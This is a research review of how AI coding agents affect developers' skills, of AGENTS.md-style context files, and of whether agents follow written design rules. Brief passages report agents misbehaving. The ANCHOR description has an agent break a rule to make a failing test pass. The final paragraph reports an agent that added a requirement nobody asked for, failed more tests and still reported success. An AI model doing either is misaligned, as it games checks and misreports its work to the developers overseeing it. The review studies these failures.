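The review points out that the study was not randomised. It compared different patients at different times of year, so the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could account for part of the fall. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the system. The study suggests that continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it. Reduced attention still harms patients, but it might recover much sooner than a lost skill.

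van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the interpretation. They call the change "skill reallocation": doctors practise spotting growths less because the system does it reliably, and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. This is a fair point about what hospitals should do, but it explains the decline rather than disputing it. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

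One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% after losing it. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no lasting gain or loss once the AI was removed.

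The Norwegian result weakens the case for rapid deskilling but is not conclusive. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the one in Poland. AI hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants at an IT services firm who had depended on software for much longer. They had used it continuously for more than a decade to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. When the firm withdrew the software, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

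*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of a single firm, and it did not test what the accountants could do before the software arrived. Some of the staff had probably changed over the ten years, and newcomers may never have learned the manual procedure. The case is most useful for showing how workers and their managers can fail to notice a loss of skill while the software is running. The paper argues that reliance on automation makes workers less aware of what they are doing, less likely to maintain their competence and worse at assessing the output.

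Like the doctors and accountants, developers remain responsible for work that a tool now does, but the size and speed of those groups' skill losses don't apply to developers. A doctor has to spot a growth as the camera passes, whereas a developer can reread a suspicious function and run it. The accountants' software handled a stable routine for ten years, while most developers have used agents for a year or two and still read or edit some of the code.

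### The missing test on developers

No published study appears to directly test how well experienced developers work without AI after using it for a long time. In the nearest studies, Vella and Blincoe followed professional engineers over time and asked about their perceptions, while Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers. The logs showed that AI users wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. The deletions could reflect careful correction or a lot of bad code, but either way they don't measure what the developers could do alone.

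Claims that AI erodes skills sometimes rest on studies that don't show experienced developers losing an ability they once had. Scientific American's subheading says that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers", but its evidence on engineers is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which tested whether people learned something new. In a section on skill atrophy, Michels and colleagues cite a study of 1,032 university students that linked dependence on AI to "cognitive inertia" and weaker innovation.

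Skill decay could also distort research on productivity. Becker and colleagues warn that if developers' unaided skills atrophy, AI will seem to speed them up more than it does. Suppose a task takes a developer ten hours alone and eight with AI, a saving of 20%. Two years later she still needs eight hours with AI but now needs twelve without it. The measured saving has risen to 33%, although she is no faster with AI than before. Decay could explain some of the change between METR's two experiments, and so could better tools. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same developers comparable tasks without AI at both dates.

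### What developers report, and what they avoid

There are no direct tests of experienced developers, so much of the evidence about them is self-reported. Malouf, who has been coding for over a decade, describes taking a coding test partly to see whether he still could. The problem was simple, and he could have taught someone the solution, but he couldn't write it. He gave up, surprised that he could no longer build a tree (a basic way of organising data) in Java. He thought his knowledge of architecture was intact and only the "muscles of execution" had withered.

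His failure at a specific task is more informative than a general feeling of decline. But it was one attempt with no earlier score to compare it with, and coding tests often require code that working developers rarely write from memory. He might have regained the skill after an afternoon's practice.

Jacob Rockowitz, in *Vibing Drupal*, writes that his problem-solving and coding have atrophied from lack of use. Rockowitz works on Webform, a large add-on for the website system Drupal. He doesn't expect to code anything that complex again, though he can imagine planning and building Webform's next version with AI. He also believes that working with agents encourages him to develop his thinking and planning. Both men report losing the ability to implement while keeping or improving their grasp of design, as one would expect if people lose the skills they stop practising. But this account flatters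 them, and neither tested his design skills.

Osmani, now an engineer at Anthropic, reports in TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* that nothing in his daily work forces him to think critically now that so much of it runs through agents. He predicts that unused skills will disappear "probably faster than you might guess".

METR's second experiment, in which many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, is often cited as evidence of dependence. The experiment collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. METR says that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

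These developers were reluctant to work without AI, but that doesn't mean they were unable to. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 without. He evidently believed he could do them, and someone whose skills are intact could reasonably avoid 18 hours of extra work. Another developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. That could reflect inability, but it could just as well reflect boredom or a deadline. METR thinks developers have grown more reluctant mainly because they expect more help from AI than they used to.

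People who are reluctant to do a task unaided can still become unable to do it. According to studies that Krakauer cites, pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence, so they prefer the autopilot and get even less practice. A developer who saves every 20-hour task for the agent misses the work that would have given her the most practice. METR's finding is stronger evidence of reduced practice among some developers than of skills already lost.

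### Whether the lost skills still matter

Many developers reply that it doesn't matter if they forget how to do what the model does well, much as few programmers miss writing the machine code that compilers now produce. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept the loss of obsolete skills as a consequence of technology, but they worry about workers who remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. For developers, whether losing a skill matters therefore depends on whether they still use it to check a model's work.

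Recalling syntax mostly fails this test. A developer who has forgotten how to write a loop in Java can usually still recognise one, and a compiler will report a missing bracket. *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that developers do notice: an agent inventing a function or library that doesn't exist. Automatic checks catch many of these too. Malouf's failure at the coding test may therefore have mattered little in his work, unless forgetting how to write a data structure also makes it harder to see when the model has used the wrong one.

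Code reviewers still need to be able to read code. Osmani describes a 600-line change with sensible names and passing tests, in which the agent altered the order of operations in a database transaction. In an online shop, such a change might make the program charge a customer before confirming that the item is in stock. Because the code runs and looks normal, someone has to follow what it does to find the problem, unless a test covers that case.

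At least until recently, using AI still involved plenty of close code reading. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. It also stresses that the agent was limited and worked interactively. A stronger agent produces longer changes with fewer obvious faults, which gives its users less reason to read the code closely even though there is more of it.

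Debugging skill matters most when the agent gets the diagnosis wrong. Osmani describes pasting in an error and accepting a fix that works. A related fault turns up two weeks later because the fix removed only the symptom. A developer who can trace a fault to its cause might have questioned the fix on the first day. As models improve, they will repair more of their own mistakes, so developers will debug less often. But the remaining faults will tend to be the hard ones, and developers will have had less practice at debugging.

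Having the skill doesn't guarantee that a developer will use it. Osmani cites three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people, who accepted the AI's wrong answers 73% of the time. The experiments didn't test programmers and were too short for anyone to lose a skill. A developer who approves a faulty change may be able to find the fault but not have looked for it, in which case more coding practice won't help much.

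Osmani recommends that developers who want to keep the skill write some code without the agent every week, partly to find out whether they still can. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals schedule work with the AI switched off and track doctors' results with and without it. Nobody has established how much practice a developer needs. *Procedural skill retention and decay* says occasional practice may slow decay, but an hour a week on easy code would probably do little to maintain a developer's ability to debug a large system.

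## Documentation written for coding agents

Because a coding agent keeps no memory between sessions, developers have to write down whatever it can't work out from the code. It may need to be told, for example, that a full test run takes 25 minutes or that the team is halfway through replacing its shopping cart. Developers can repeat these facts in every request or write them once in a context file.

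The context file also preserves instructions that developers would otherwise type once and lose, because it stays in the project along with a record of every change to it. Developers rarely save their prompts (the requests they type to a model), as Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*.

### What a context file contains

Here is a short invented example for an online shop:

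```
# Online shop

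## Commands
- Test one folder: make test DIR=src/orders
- Do not run the full test suite. It takes 25 minutes.

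## Where things are
- src/pages/   product and checkout pages
- src/orders/  orders and refunds
- src/db/      database access

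## Rules
- Code in src/pages/ must not import from src/db/.
- Give every refund request a unique number,
  because the network can send a request twice.
- Do not add features to src/old-cart/. We are replacing it.

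## Before you finish
- Run the tests for every folder you changed.
```

With the commands, the agent doesn't have to guess how this team runs its tests. The lines under "Where things are" are path claims, which anyone can check by looking for the folders. The rule about `src/pages/` is a dependency rule that keeps the shop's page code away from the database. The refund rule records what Ben learned from an afternoon spent on a double refund, and it includes the reason. The line about the old cart describes a plan, which the agent could not have found in the code. The last line defines what counts as finished, which is a planning decision.

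Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users). In October 2026, 26.3% of them had a file of instructions for coding agents, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. In late 2025, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues had found context files in only 466 of 10,000 popular, mature projects, or about 5%. The samples differ, but much of the gap is probably real growth.

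In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files from projects that agents were already contributing to, and labelled a random sample of 332 by hand. Of these, 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% implementation details such as coding style, and 68.1% architecture. Only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance. Some projects may handle security elsewhere, for instance with an automatic scanner, so the low figure doesn't prove neglect. But an agent that has read only the context file would usually start work without project-specific security advice.

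Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also describe the files as hard to read. They used a standard formula, Flesch Reading Ease, which gives lower scores to long sentences and long words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The median readability score was 42 for Claude Code files and 51 for files for Codex, OpenAI's agent, compared with 60 to 70 for an average newspaper. However, the scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with one person's ratings of 100 of the files as easy, normal or hard. High-scoring files were mostly flat lists of commands, while low-scoring files often had the fullest descriptions of the architecture. The scores are therefore poor evidence that developers would struggle with the files.

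A more serious weakness is that the files often give no reasons for their directives. Zarzycki used language models to sort 341,852 statements from the files and found that 74% of the directives came without a reason. Most projects gave a reason somewhere, but only 10.8% cited an incident or other evidence for any of their directives. These figures are approximate. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements independently, the models' labels matched his 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but at most half the time on its subject.

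If the refund rule in the invented file ended after "unique number", an agent could still follow it. But a developer who wanted to simplify the refund code a year later couldn't tell whether the rule still mattered, and might delete a vital safeguard or keep a pointless one. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term intent debt for goals and constraints that a team recorded unclearly or not at all. By her definition, many context files reduce intent debt only partly, because developers have written down what they want but not why. Nobody seems to know whether reasons also help the agents, and Zarzycki calls this an open question.

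### How often developers update the files

Software teams are notorious for writing documentation once and then forgetting it, and studies differ on how many context files go unedited. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed after they were created. Ghimire and Damian put the share at 38% for context files in general, using data from early 2026. In Zarzycki's sample of popular projects, it was about 18% by October 2026. Files in the later samples had often had more time to change, and popular projects may also maintain theirs more carefully. An unedited file isn't necessarily out of date, since the code it describes may not have changed.

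When developers do edit a context file, they usually change its substance. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 edits made after the files first appeared, and 92 added, reworded or removed instructions. Some edits record what a developer has just learned. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues describe a developer who fixed an unreliable test and, in the same change, updated the instructions on how the agent should handle such tests.

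In the sample of 100 edits, 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. A file that only grows will eventually contain instructions for problems that no longer exist, and the agent will read them in every session. So far, length alone does not seem to do much harm. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents and found that the length of a file had no significant effect on the results.

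### Whether the files match the code

If a context file describes a folder that doesn't exist, an agent may put new code in the wrong place, whereas a person will usually notice the error and ask someone. To find out how often context files contain such errors, Ghimire and Damian checked 3,602 of them from 3,346 open-source projects. They also checked each project's README, which introduces the project to people.

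A program collected every path claim from both kinds of file and looked for the named file or folder in the project. The context files contained 41,090 path claims, and the READMEs of the same projects contained 1,857. Ghimire and Damian conclude that developers describe their project's layout far more for agents than for people. The comparison slightly favours context files, because the sample included only projects whose context file contained at least one path claim. But this excluded only about one project in eight, so it can't explain a 22-fold difference. Developers may also describe the layout for people in places the study did not cover, such as a contributor's guide or a website.

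The program failed to find 5.3% of the paths in context files and 12.2% of those in READMEs. Many of these weren't mistakes; for example, a README often shows a path in the user's own project. Ghimire reviewed 300 of the missing paths by hand and found that 42% of those from context files and 29% of those from READMEs were real errors. This gives estimated error rates of about 2.2% (5.3% × 0.42) and 3.5% (12.2% × 0.29), so by this measure context files are at least as accurate as READMEs. Slightly more than half of the errors had been there from the start, such as references to planned folders that nobody created. The others appeared when somebody moved or deleted the code.

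The check covered only whether a path existed. If a developer moved the refund code out of `src/orders/` but left the folder in place, the line "orders and refunds" would be wrong but still pass. Such errors are harder to count, and probably more misleading than a missing folder, because nothing alerts the agent to them. Ghimire and Damian cite an earlier study of 356 projects, which found that in 23% of them at least one name of a function or other piece of code no longer existed. The rules in context files are less reliable than the paths. When the dependency rules were written, the code already broke 18% of those that Ghimire and Damian could check.

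Ghimire and Damian then replayed each project's history to see what happened when the code changed. Of 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale because someone removed or renamed the path. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale claims, mostly in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that moved the code. Claims that nobody fixed at once tended to stay wrong, and those still unfixed at the end of the study had been stale for a median of 59 days. People fixed 84% of stale claims in READMEs, but there were only 75 stale claims in that group.

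These files are better maintained than research on older documentation would suggest. Ghimire and Damian offer two possible reasons: an agent fails visibly when the map is wrong, and agents may correct the file themselves when they move code. If the second is common, the map's accuracy is partly the agents' work and is weaker evidence of developers' habits.

The study followed each claim for a median of only 1.7 months. About 1% of claims went stale each month. If that continued for a year, roughly 11% would go stale, and if people still left 39% of those unfixed, 4% to 5% of all claims would be wrong from staleness alone. The rate could fall once a project's layout settles. Half of the stale claims whose timing is known went stale within 20 days of being written, but a study this short would find mostly early cases anyway. It also cannot show whether developers will still maintain these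 files once the novelty has worn off.

### Whether the files help agents

The discipline claim depends partly on context files being useful, because developers will probably stop writing them if they make no difference. Three experiments in 2026 gave agents the same tasks with and without a context file.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects, using context files that the projects' developers had committed. They also tested files that the agents generated, both on the same tasks and on 300 more from well-known projects. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex redo 124 changes of at most 100 lines each from ten projects. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, with 288 scored runs in total.

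| Experiment | Effect on success | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Up 2.4%, which could be chance | About 3 more steps per task; cost up by at most 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | Down 0.5% to 2%, which could be chance | Cost up 20% to 23% |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 29%; median output down 17% |
| Khatri | Claude Code 53% without the file, 56% with it; Codex 59% without, 57% with | No consistent change |

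Neither experiment that measured success found a clear improvement. Khatri's is weak evidence on its own because it was small. He calculates that an experiment of that size would miss a 30-point improvement more than four times in ten. Gloaguen and colleagues used many more tasks, so their result is stronger evidence that developers' files make at most a modest difference to whether an agent completes a task.

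The results on effort conflict. Khatri suggests this is because the earlier studies tested agents from different companies, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four agents Gloaguen and colleagues tested was Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model Lulla and colleagues used. With developers' files, this agent took slightly more steps and did about 20% more reasoning before it acted.

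The tasks and the measures may matter more. Lulla and colleagues tested only small changes, and only in projects whose context files covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. With a context file, the agent wrote less, but the median total of text it read and wrote hardly changed. This is good evidence that a context file can make an agent quicker at small jobs, but weaker evidence that it makes the agent cheaper to run. They checked only a sample of the changes, and only to confirm that they were not empty or trivial, so some of the faster runs may have produced wrong code.

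Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents acted on the context files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a context file, agents also ran more tests and read more of the project, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But agents given an overview of the project did not reach the files they needed to change in noticeably fewer steps. Agents can search a project's folders in seconds, so the overview that developers keep so accurate may be the part of the file that agents need least.

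Khatri looked at tasks the agents had nearly completed, to see whether one more fact would have let them finish. In one, the program had to renew a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. In another, the agent built a complicated, buggy optimisation. Khatri concludes that such failures came from a lack of programming skill, which a context file doesn't supply, rather than a lack of knowledge about the project.

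However, these experiments probably understate how useful the files are. Both used tests that the agent couldn't see to check whether the program worked. In the invented shop, an agent could break the rule by connecting the product page directly to the database and still pass them all. Much of what developers write in context files concerns how the code should look and how the agent should work, which these tests mostly don't check. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves recommend using the files to describe a project's unusual conventions, provided that developers leave out whatever the README already covers.

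In one of Khatri's projects, a single line in the context file may have helped without affecting the final score. The line was a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and attempts with the file took 23% less time. These results come from only five tasks and could be chance, but the explanation is plausible because, without the warning, an agent can find out how slow the tests are only by running them.

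### A developer who deleted his files

Files such as AGENTS.md may become less useful as models improve. After moving to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Rockowitz deleted his AGENTS.md and nearly all the other instructions he had installed. One package had made the agent plan, test and review its work, but he found that the newer model planned well without it. Another contained best practices for Drupal, and after removing it he "did not observe a significant decline in code quality".

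He didn't run a controlled comparison, and Drupal is a favourable case because, as he points out, models have probably learned its conventions from years of public discussion, which would not be true of a company's private payment system. He also thinks that older and cheaper models still need the instructions. But his experience and the experiments, which used older models than his, both suggest that general advice adds little to what a capable agent can work out for itself.

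He kept the rules that the agent must label its commits as AI-assisted and that he must review every change before it commits or publishes anything. He also wrote instructions that describe his own routine for maintaining his projects. Even a stronger model would need these rules and instructions, because they express his decisions about how he wants to work, which don't appear in the code.

This complicates the discipline claim. If developers document mainly because agents fail without documentation, better agents will weaken the incentive. The documentation that survived would record preferences, plans and reasons, but few developers have been writing down their reasons. Rockowitz is still working on his documentation, though, reviewing his README files to make them accurate and keep them close to the code. This should help people as well as agents.

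### Who writes the files and who reads them

Developers don't always write context files themselves. Claude Code and Codex both have a command that reads the project and drafts one. If one agent writes the file and another reads it, the project gains a document, but its developers may not have explained or decided anything.

Zarzycki looked for signs that agent instructions had been automated or copied. In 15.8% of projects with such instructions, the text matched the typical output of a drafting command, and in 17.7% the file first appeared in a commit with an agent's mark. If we also count text that a tool had inserted or that several projects shared, about a third of the projects showed at least one such sign. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 25% of the files first appeared in a commit with a visible trace of an agent.

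The true share is probably higher, because some tools leave no mark and a developer can paste in a model's text under her own name. Some projects forbid agents to label their commits. But an agent's draft is often only a starting point. Developers or agents later edited 82% of the instructions that showed signs of a drafting command, about the same share as for the rest. About a quarter of all commits that touched these files carried an agent's mark. Most context files may well be joint work, though nobody can tell from the files alone how much developers and agents each contributed.

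Who writes the file seems to make some difference to how useful it is. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents did significantly better with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038), although neither kind was clearly better or worse than having no file. Nearly all the files that three of the four agents generated included a project overview, which turned out not to help. This makes sense, because an agent that drafts a file from the code can mostly only repeat what the next agent could find there. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) also found that generated instructions often captured the general purpose of a section but left out individual requirements, conditions or constraints, which somebody who knows the project has to supply.

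No study appears to have measured how often people read context files. Nearly all the directives that Zarzycki analysed addressed an agent, and only 8.3% of projects included any for human contributors. But the content would suit a person too. Zarzycki compares it to a compact guide for new staff that explains what the project is, which commands to run and how to work. If a team had never written this down, the file might save a new developer a day of asking questions.

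Writing the file could also benefit its author, who has to decide what the rules are before stating them. But her colleagues may not share her view, or even know what she wrote. Ghimire and Damian point out that a context file may record one person's understanding, the whole team's, or a mixture of the actual design and the intended one. They are now studying student teams, comparing each member's beliefs about the system with those of the other members, with the context file and with the code.

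It is also unclear how much of this documentation is additional. When a team writes an AGENTS.md, it may be recording things it had never written down, or moving text from a README or a contributor's guide. Ghimire and Damian counted path claims in both kinds of file at a single point in time, so their figures can't show whether the text was new or moved. To find out, researchers would have to compare everything a project's developers wrote before and after they began using agents.

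### Documentation meant for people

AI can also help with documentation for human readers, such as manuals and code comments, and surveys suggest that this documentation has improved. DORA, a Google research programme that studies how teams deliver software, surveyed software professionals in 2024 about their work and use of AI. DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) associates a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.5% increase in documentation quality. This was more than twice the gain for any other aspect of teams' work in that analysis, including code quality.

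"Documentation quality" here means how reliable, easy to find, up to date and helpful people rated their internal documents. DORA itself is unsure whether the documents improved because AI wrote them, or people lowered their standards because AI helps them make sense of poor ones. Suppose a developer asks a chatbot to find the refund procedure in a badly organised 80-page manual and gets the right answer in ten seconds. She might well rate the manual as more helpful than last year, although nobody has changed it.

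DORA's results give another reason for caution. In earlier years, DORA found that better documentation led to better software delivery, but in this survey higher AI adoption went with both better-rated documentation and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. DORA suspects that AI led people to make larger changes, which cause more failures, and this could have outweighed any benefit from better documentation. The survey data also can't rule out that well-organised teams both document better and adopt AI sooner.

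More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar problems. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, which covers more than 500 organisations in 2026, counts documentation quality among the "clearest, least-contested wins". But DX sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and documentation may have improved for reasons other than AI, even during a period of heavy AI use. Comparisons with teams that don't use AI have also become difficult, because 95% of respondents to Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* already used AI by mid-2025.

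A more direct test than asking people to rate the documentation would be to have developers who are new to a project complete a task with only its documentation to help them. Researchers could compare versions from before and after the team adopted AI. The developers would have to work without a chatbot, or the test would again measure how well AI can use bad documents.

Even a positive result would apply more to the people who read documentation than to those who write it, because, as DORA notes, people use AI to generate documentation. If Ana's agent writes a guide to how refunds work, a colleague may learn from it, but Ana may not notice that she can't explain refunds herself, as she might have if she had tried to write the guide.

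## Stating and enforcing design rules

According to the discipline claim, working with agents makes developers state design rules that they used to keep in their heads. But a stated rule improves a project only if the code follows it. Suppose the online shop's client code runs in each customer's browser, while its server code runs on the shop's own computers and holds the database password. The developers want a rule that the client must not import from the server. If a client file imports a server file, the tool that packages the client may include server code, and perhaps the password, in what every visitor downloads.

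Before agents, a senior developer might have enforced this rule from memory while reviewing colleagues' code. Now a developer may write it in a context file for the agent to follow. The team can also turn it into an automatic check that runs on every change. Enforcement moves from people to the agent and then to the check, and the rule can fail at any stage.

### What rules developers write

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor. They also asked 99 practitioners with experience of such rules to rate the importance of 25 kinds of rule from 1 to 5. The practitioners gave their highest average rating, 4.25, to rules about system architecture, but only 2.7% of the rules in the projects were of that kind. The most common kind, at 9.3%, was workflow conventions, such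 as running the tests before each commit, which practitioners rated among the least important.

Cai and colleagues suggest that developers write rules about visible problems, such as a misplaced file, and find broad design ideas harder to put into a short instruction. This is plausible, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. Average ratings ranged only from 3.61 to 4.25. The number of rules is also a poor measure of how much developers care about a subject, because one dependency rule can govern a whole project, while a style guide may need dozens of lines. Nearly half of the projects had a single contributor, who has less need to write down how the parts fit together.

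Explicit dependency rules seem to be uncommon in larger projects too. Among 3,346 projects with a median of 36 contributors, Ghimire and Damian found only 115 with rules that a program could check, though their keyword search will have missed some. Many of the rules they found were too vague to check. They could test only 176 of the 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, partly because some named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. The shop's rule has the same problem until somebody specifies that "the client" means `src/client/` and "the server" means `src/server/`.

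When Cai and colleagues asked practitioners what prompted them to change their rules, 78% chose correcting the AI's errors. In the projects' histories, however, only 6% of changes were classed as corrections. Most of the others extended the rules to new parts of the project or supplied background knowledge. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to people remembering frustrating errors better than routine additions. The two figures also measure different things, because practitioners could choose several reasons while each change in the histories was counted once. Two thirds of the changes left too little evidence of their purpose to classify. For example, a developer who bans an import after an agent's mistake may describe the change only as "update rules", which would leave the correction out of the count.

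Whether writing rules strengthens developers depends partly on where the rules come from. In the survey, 72% said they have AI generate rules and then refine them, 48% add rules when the AI makes a mistake, and 35% write rules from scratch (respondents could choose more than one answer). A developer who writes the client rule after finding database code in the browser has learned something about the shop, but if AI generates the same rule in a list of sixty, she may approve it without wondering why it is there.

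### Rules that describe a hoped-for design

Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules and found that the code broke 33 of them (18%) from the outset. The true share may be higher, because 5 of 40 rules that their program had passed were in fact broken. If the other rules it passed were broken at the same rate, about a quarter of all the rules would be broken.

In most of these cases, developers seem to have been writing down a design they wanted but the code did not yet have. The usual explanation for such a mismatch, that developers eroded a design that was once sound, doesn't fit most of them, because for 26 of the 33 rules every offending import was older than the project's first context file. The rules also don't look like responses to an agent's mistakes.

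It is often sensible to write a rule that existing code breaks. One team used its project's context file to tell agents not to import MUI, a library of buttons and other screen elements, because "we are actively removing it". The code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 by the end of the study. Another team banned a standard data-conversion library from its business code, which imported it in 107 places at both the start and the end. Both rules count as broken throughout, although only the first team had visibly begun to act on its rule. The second may have needed more time, since the study observed most projects for only a couple of months.

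An unmarked goal can still mislead. Imagine that forty old files in the shop's client already import from the server. An agent then has the rule in its instructions and forty counterexamples in the code, and language models often imitate the code around them. Ghimire and Damian propose experiments on whether agents then follow the text or the code, which nobody seems to have run. Meanwhile they recommend stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change:

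```
- Code in src/client/ must not import from src/server/.
  Forty older files still do. Do not add to them, and
  remove the import whenever you change one of them.
```

The longer version takes the developer a little more work, because she has to count the exceptions and decide what should happen to them. It also gives people a better record of the team's intent, since they could otherwise mistake the plan for a description of the code.

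### How well agents follow written rules

An agent can fail to apply a rule even when the rule is in its context file. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle constraints, sorts these failures by cause. The agent may overlook the client rule in a long file, or misinterpret which folders it covers. It may put another goal first, for instance by importing the server's discount function to make a failing test pass. Or it may try to comply but write an alternative that doesn't work.

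In real projects, new violations appear to be rare. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 commits that changed files covered by a dependency rule and confirmed that 14 added a violation. Five were among the 1,728 commits with a visible trace of an agent (0.29%), and nine were among the other 5,752 (0.16%). The agent rate is about 1.8 times as high, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Comparing commits within the same projects gave a plausible range from slightly lower odds of a violation with an agent to ten times higher odds. Some of the "other" commits were probably also written with agents that left no trace. A firm answer would take roughly 54,000 commits.

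To measure how often agents obey dependency rules, researchers would have to count only the changes in which an agent had a reason to break one. Most changes to the shop's client, such as making a button larger, give an agent no reason to import anything from the server, so a compliance rate above 99% across all changes doesn't show that agents obey the rules that often when they have a reason to break them.

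Experiments can create that pressure. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents build the same web service under increasingly strict requirements. At the loosest level, the agents could organise the code as they liked. The stricter levels added up to three constraints: a layered architecture, a particular database and a library for accessing it. From the loosest level to the strictest, the more capable combinations of model and agent software lost an average of 30 points in the share of test checks they passed. (Ghimire and Damian give the loss as 27 points.)

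The agents usually produced the required structure, and the lost points came mostly from mistakes in getting it to work. A program that broke a structural rule scored zero, but even without that penalty the average loss was 28 points. Requiring a layered architecture lowered scores by about 9 points on its own, while requiring a database lowered them by 14 to 19. A database adds a good deal of work to any program, so the 9-point drop is a better estimate of the effect of a design rule. The models that Dente and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2, now have much more capable successors.

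Newer models still often fail to meet every requirement at once. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) gave 47 game-development tasks to nine combinations of model and agent, including GPT-6 Astra. On average they passed at least 98% of the basic checks, but the best combination met every requirement on only 55% of the tasks, and the worst on 15%. These were requirements for games rather than design rules in particular, but occasional lapses also add up when a context file contains many rules. If an agent follows each of 50 rules in 99% of sessions, and its lapses are independent, it will follow all 50 in about 60% of sessions.

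Compliance may also weaken as a session goes on. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. Except in a control group, the context file included an instruction to begin every function with a particular comment. The odds that the agent did so fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At a steady rate, that would take compliance from 90% to about 84% after ten more functions. The actual fall was uneven, with much of it in the first few functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis. Neither the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the instruction's position in it had a detectable effect.

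McMillan's comment rule is an unusual proxy for a design rule. The agent had to remember to add the comment to every function, whereas the client rule only requires it to avoid forbidden imports, and matters only when one would be convenient. Ghimire and Damian cite a large study in which prohibitions were the most helpful rules to give an agent. An agent may therefore follow the client rule more reliably than the comment rule, although breaking the client rule even once could expose the password.

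Explaining the design to the model also seems to help. *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) found that code matched the intended architecture substantially better when the model had a document describing it. Adding a written implementation plan improved how well the program worked and how cleanly it was divided into parts. The study included only three experiments with one agent, and people oversaw the code generation. The result is compatible with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that project overviews don't help agents complete tasks, because a program can pass its tests and still have the wrong structure.

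Rules can also do harm. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave the same rules file to four agents and ran hidden tests on their work. Three passed about as many tests as they did without the file. The fourth added a requirement and its pass rate fell by a third, but it still reported success. A team that switches agents therefore can't assume that its rules will have the same effect.

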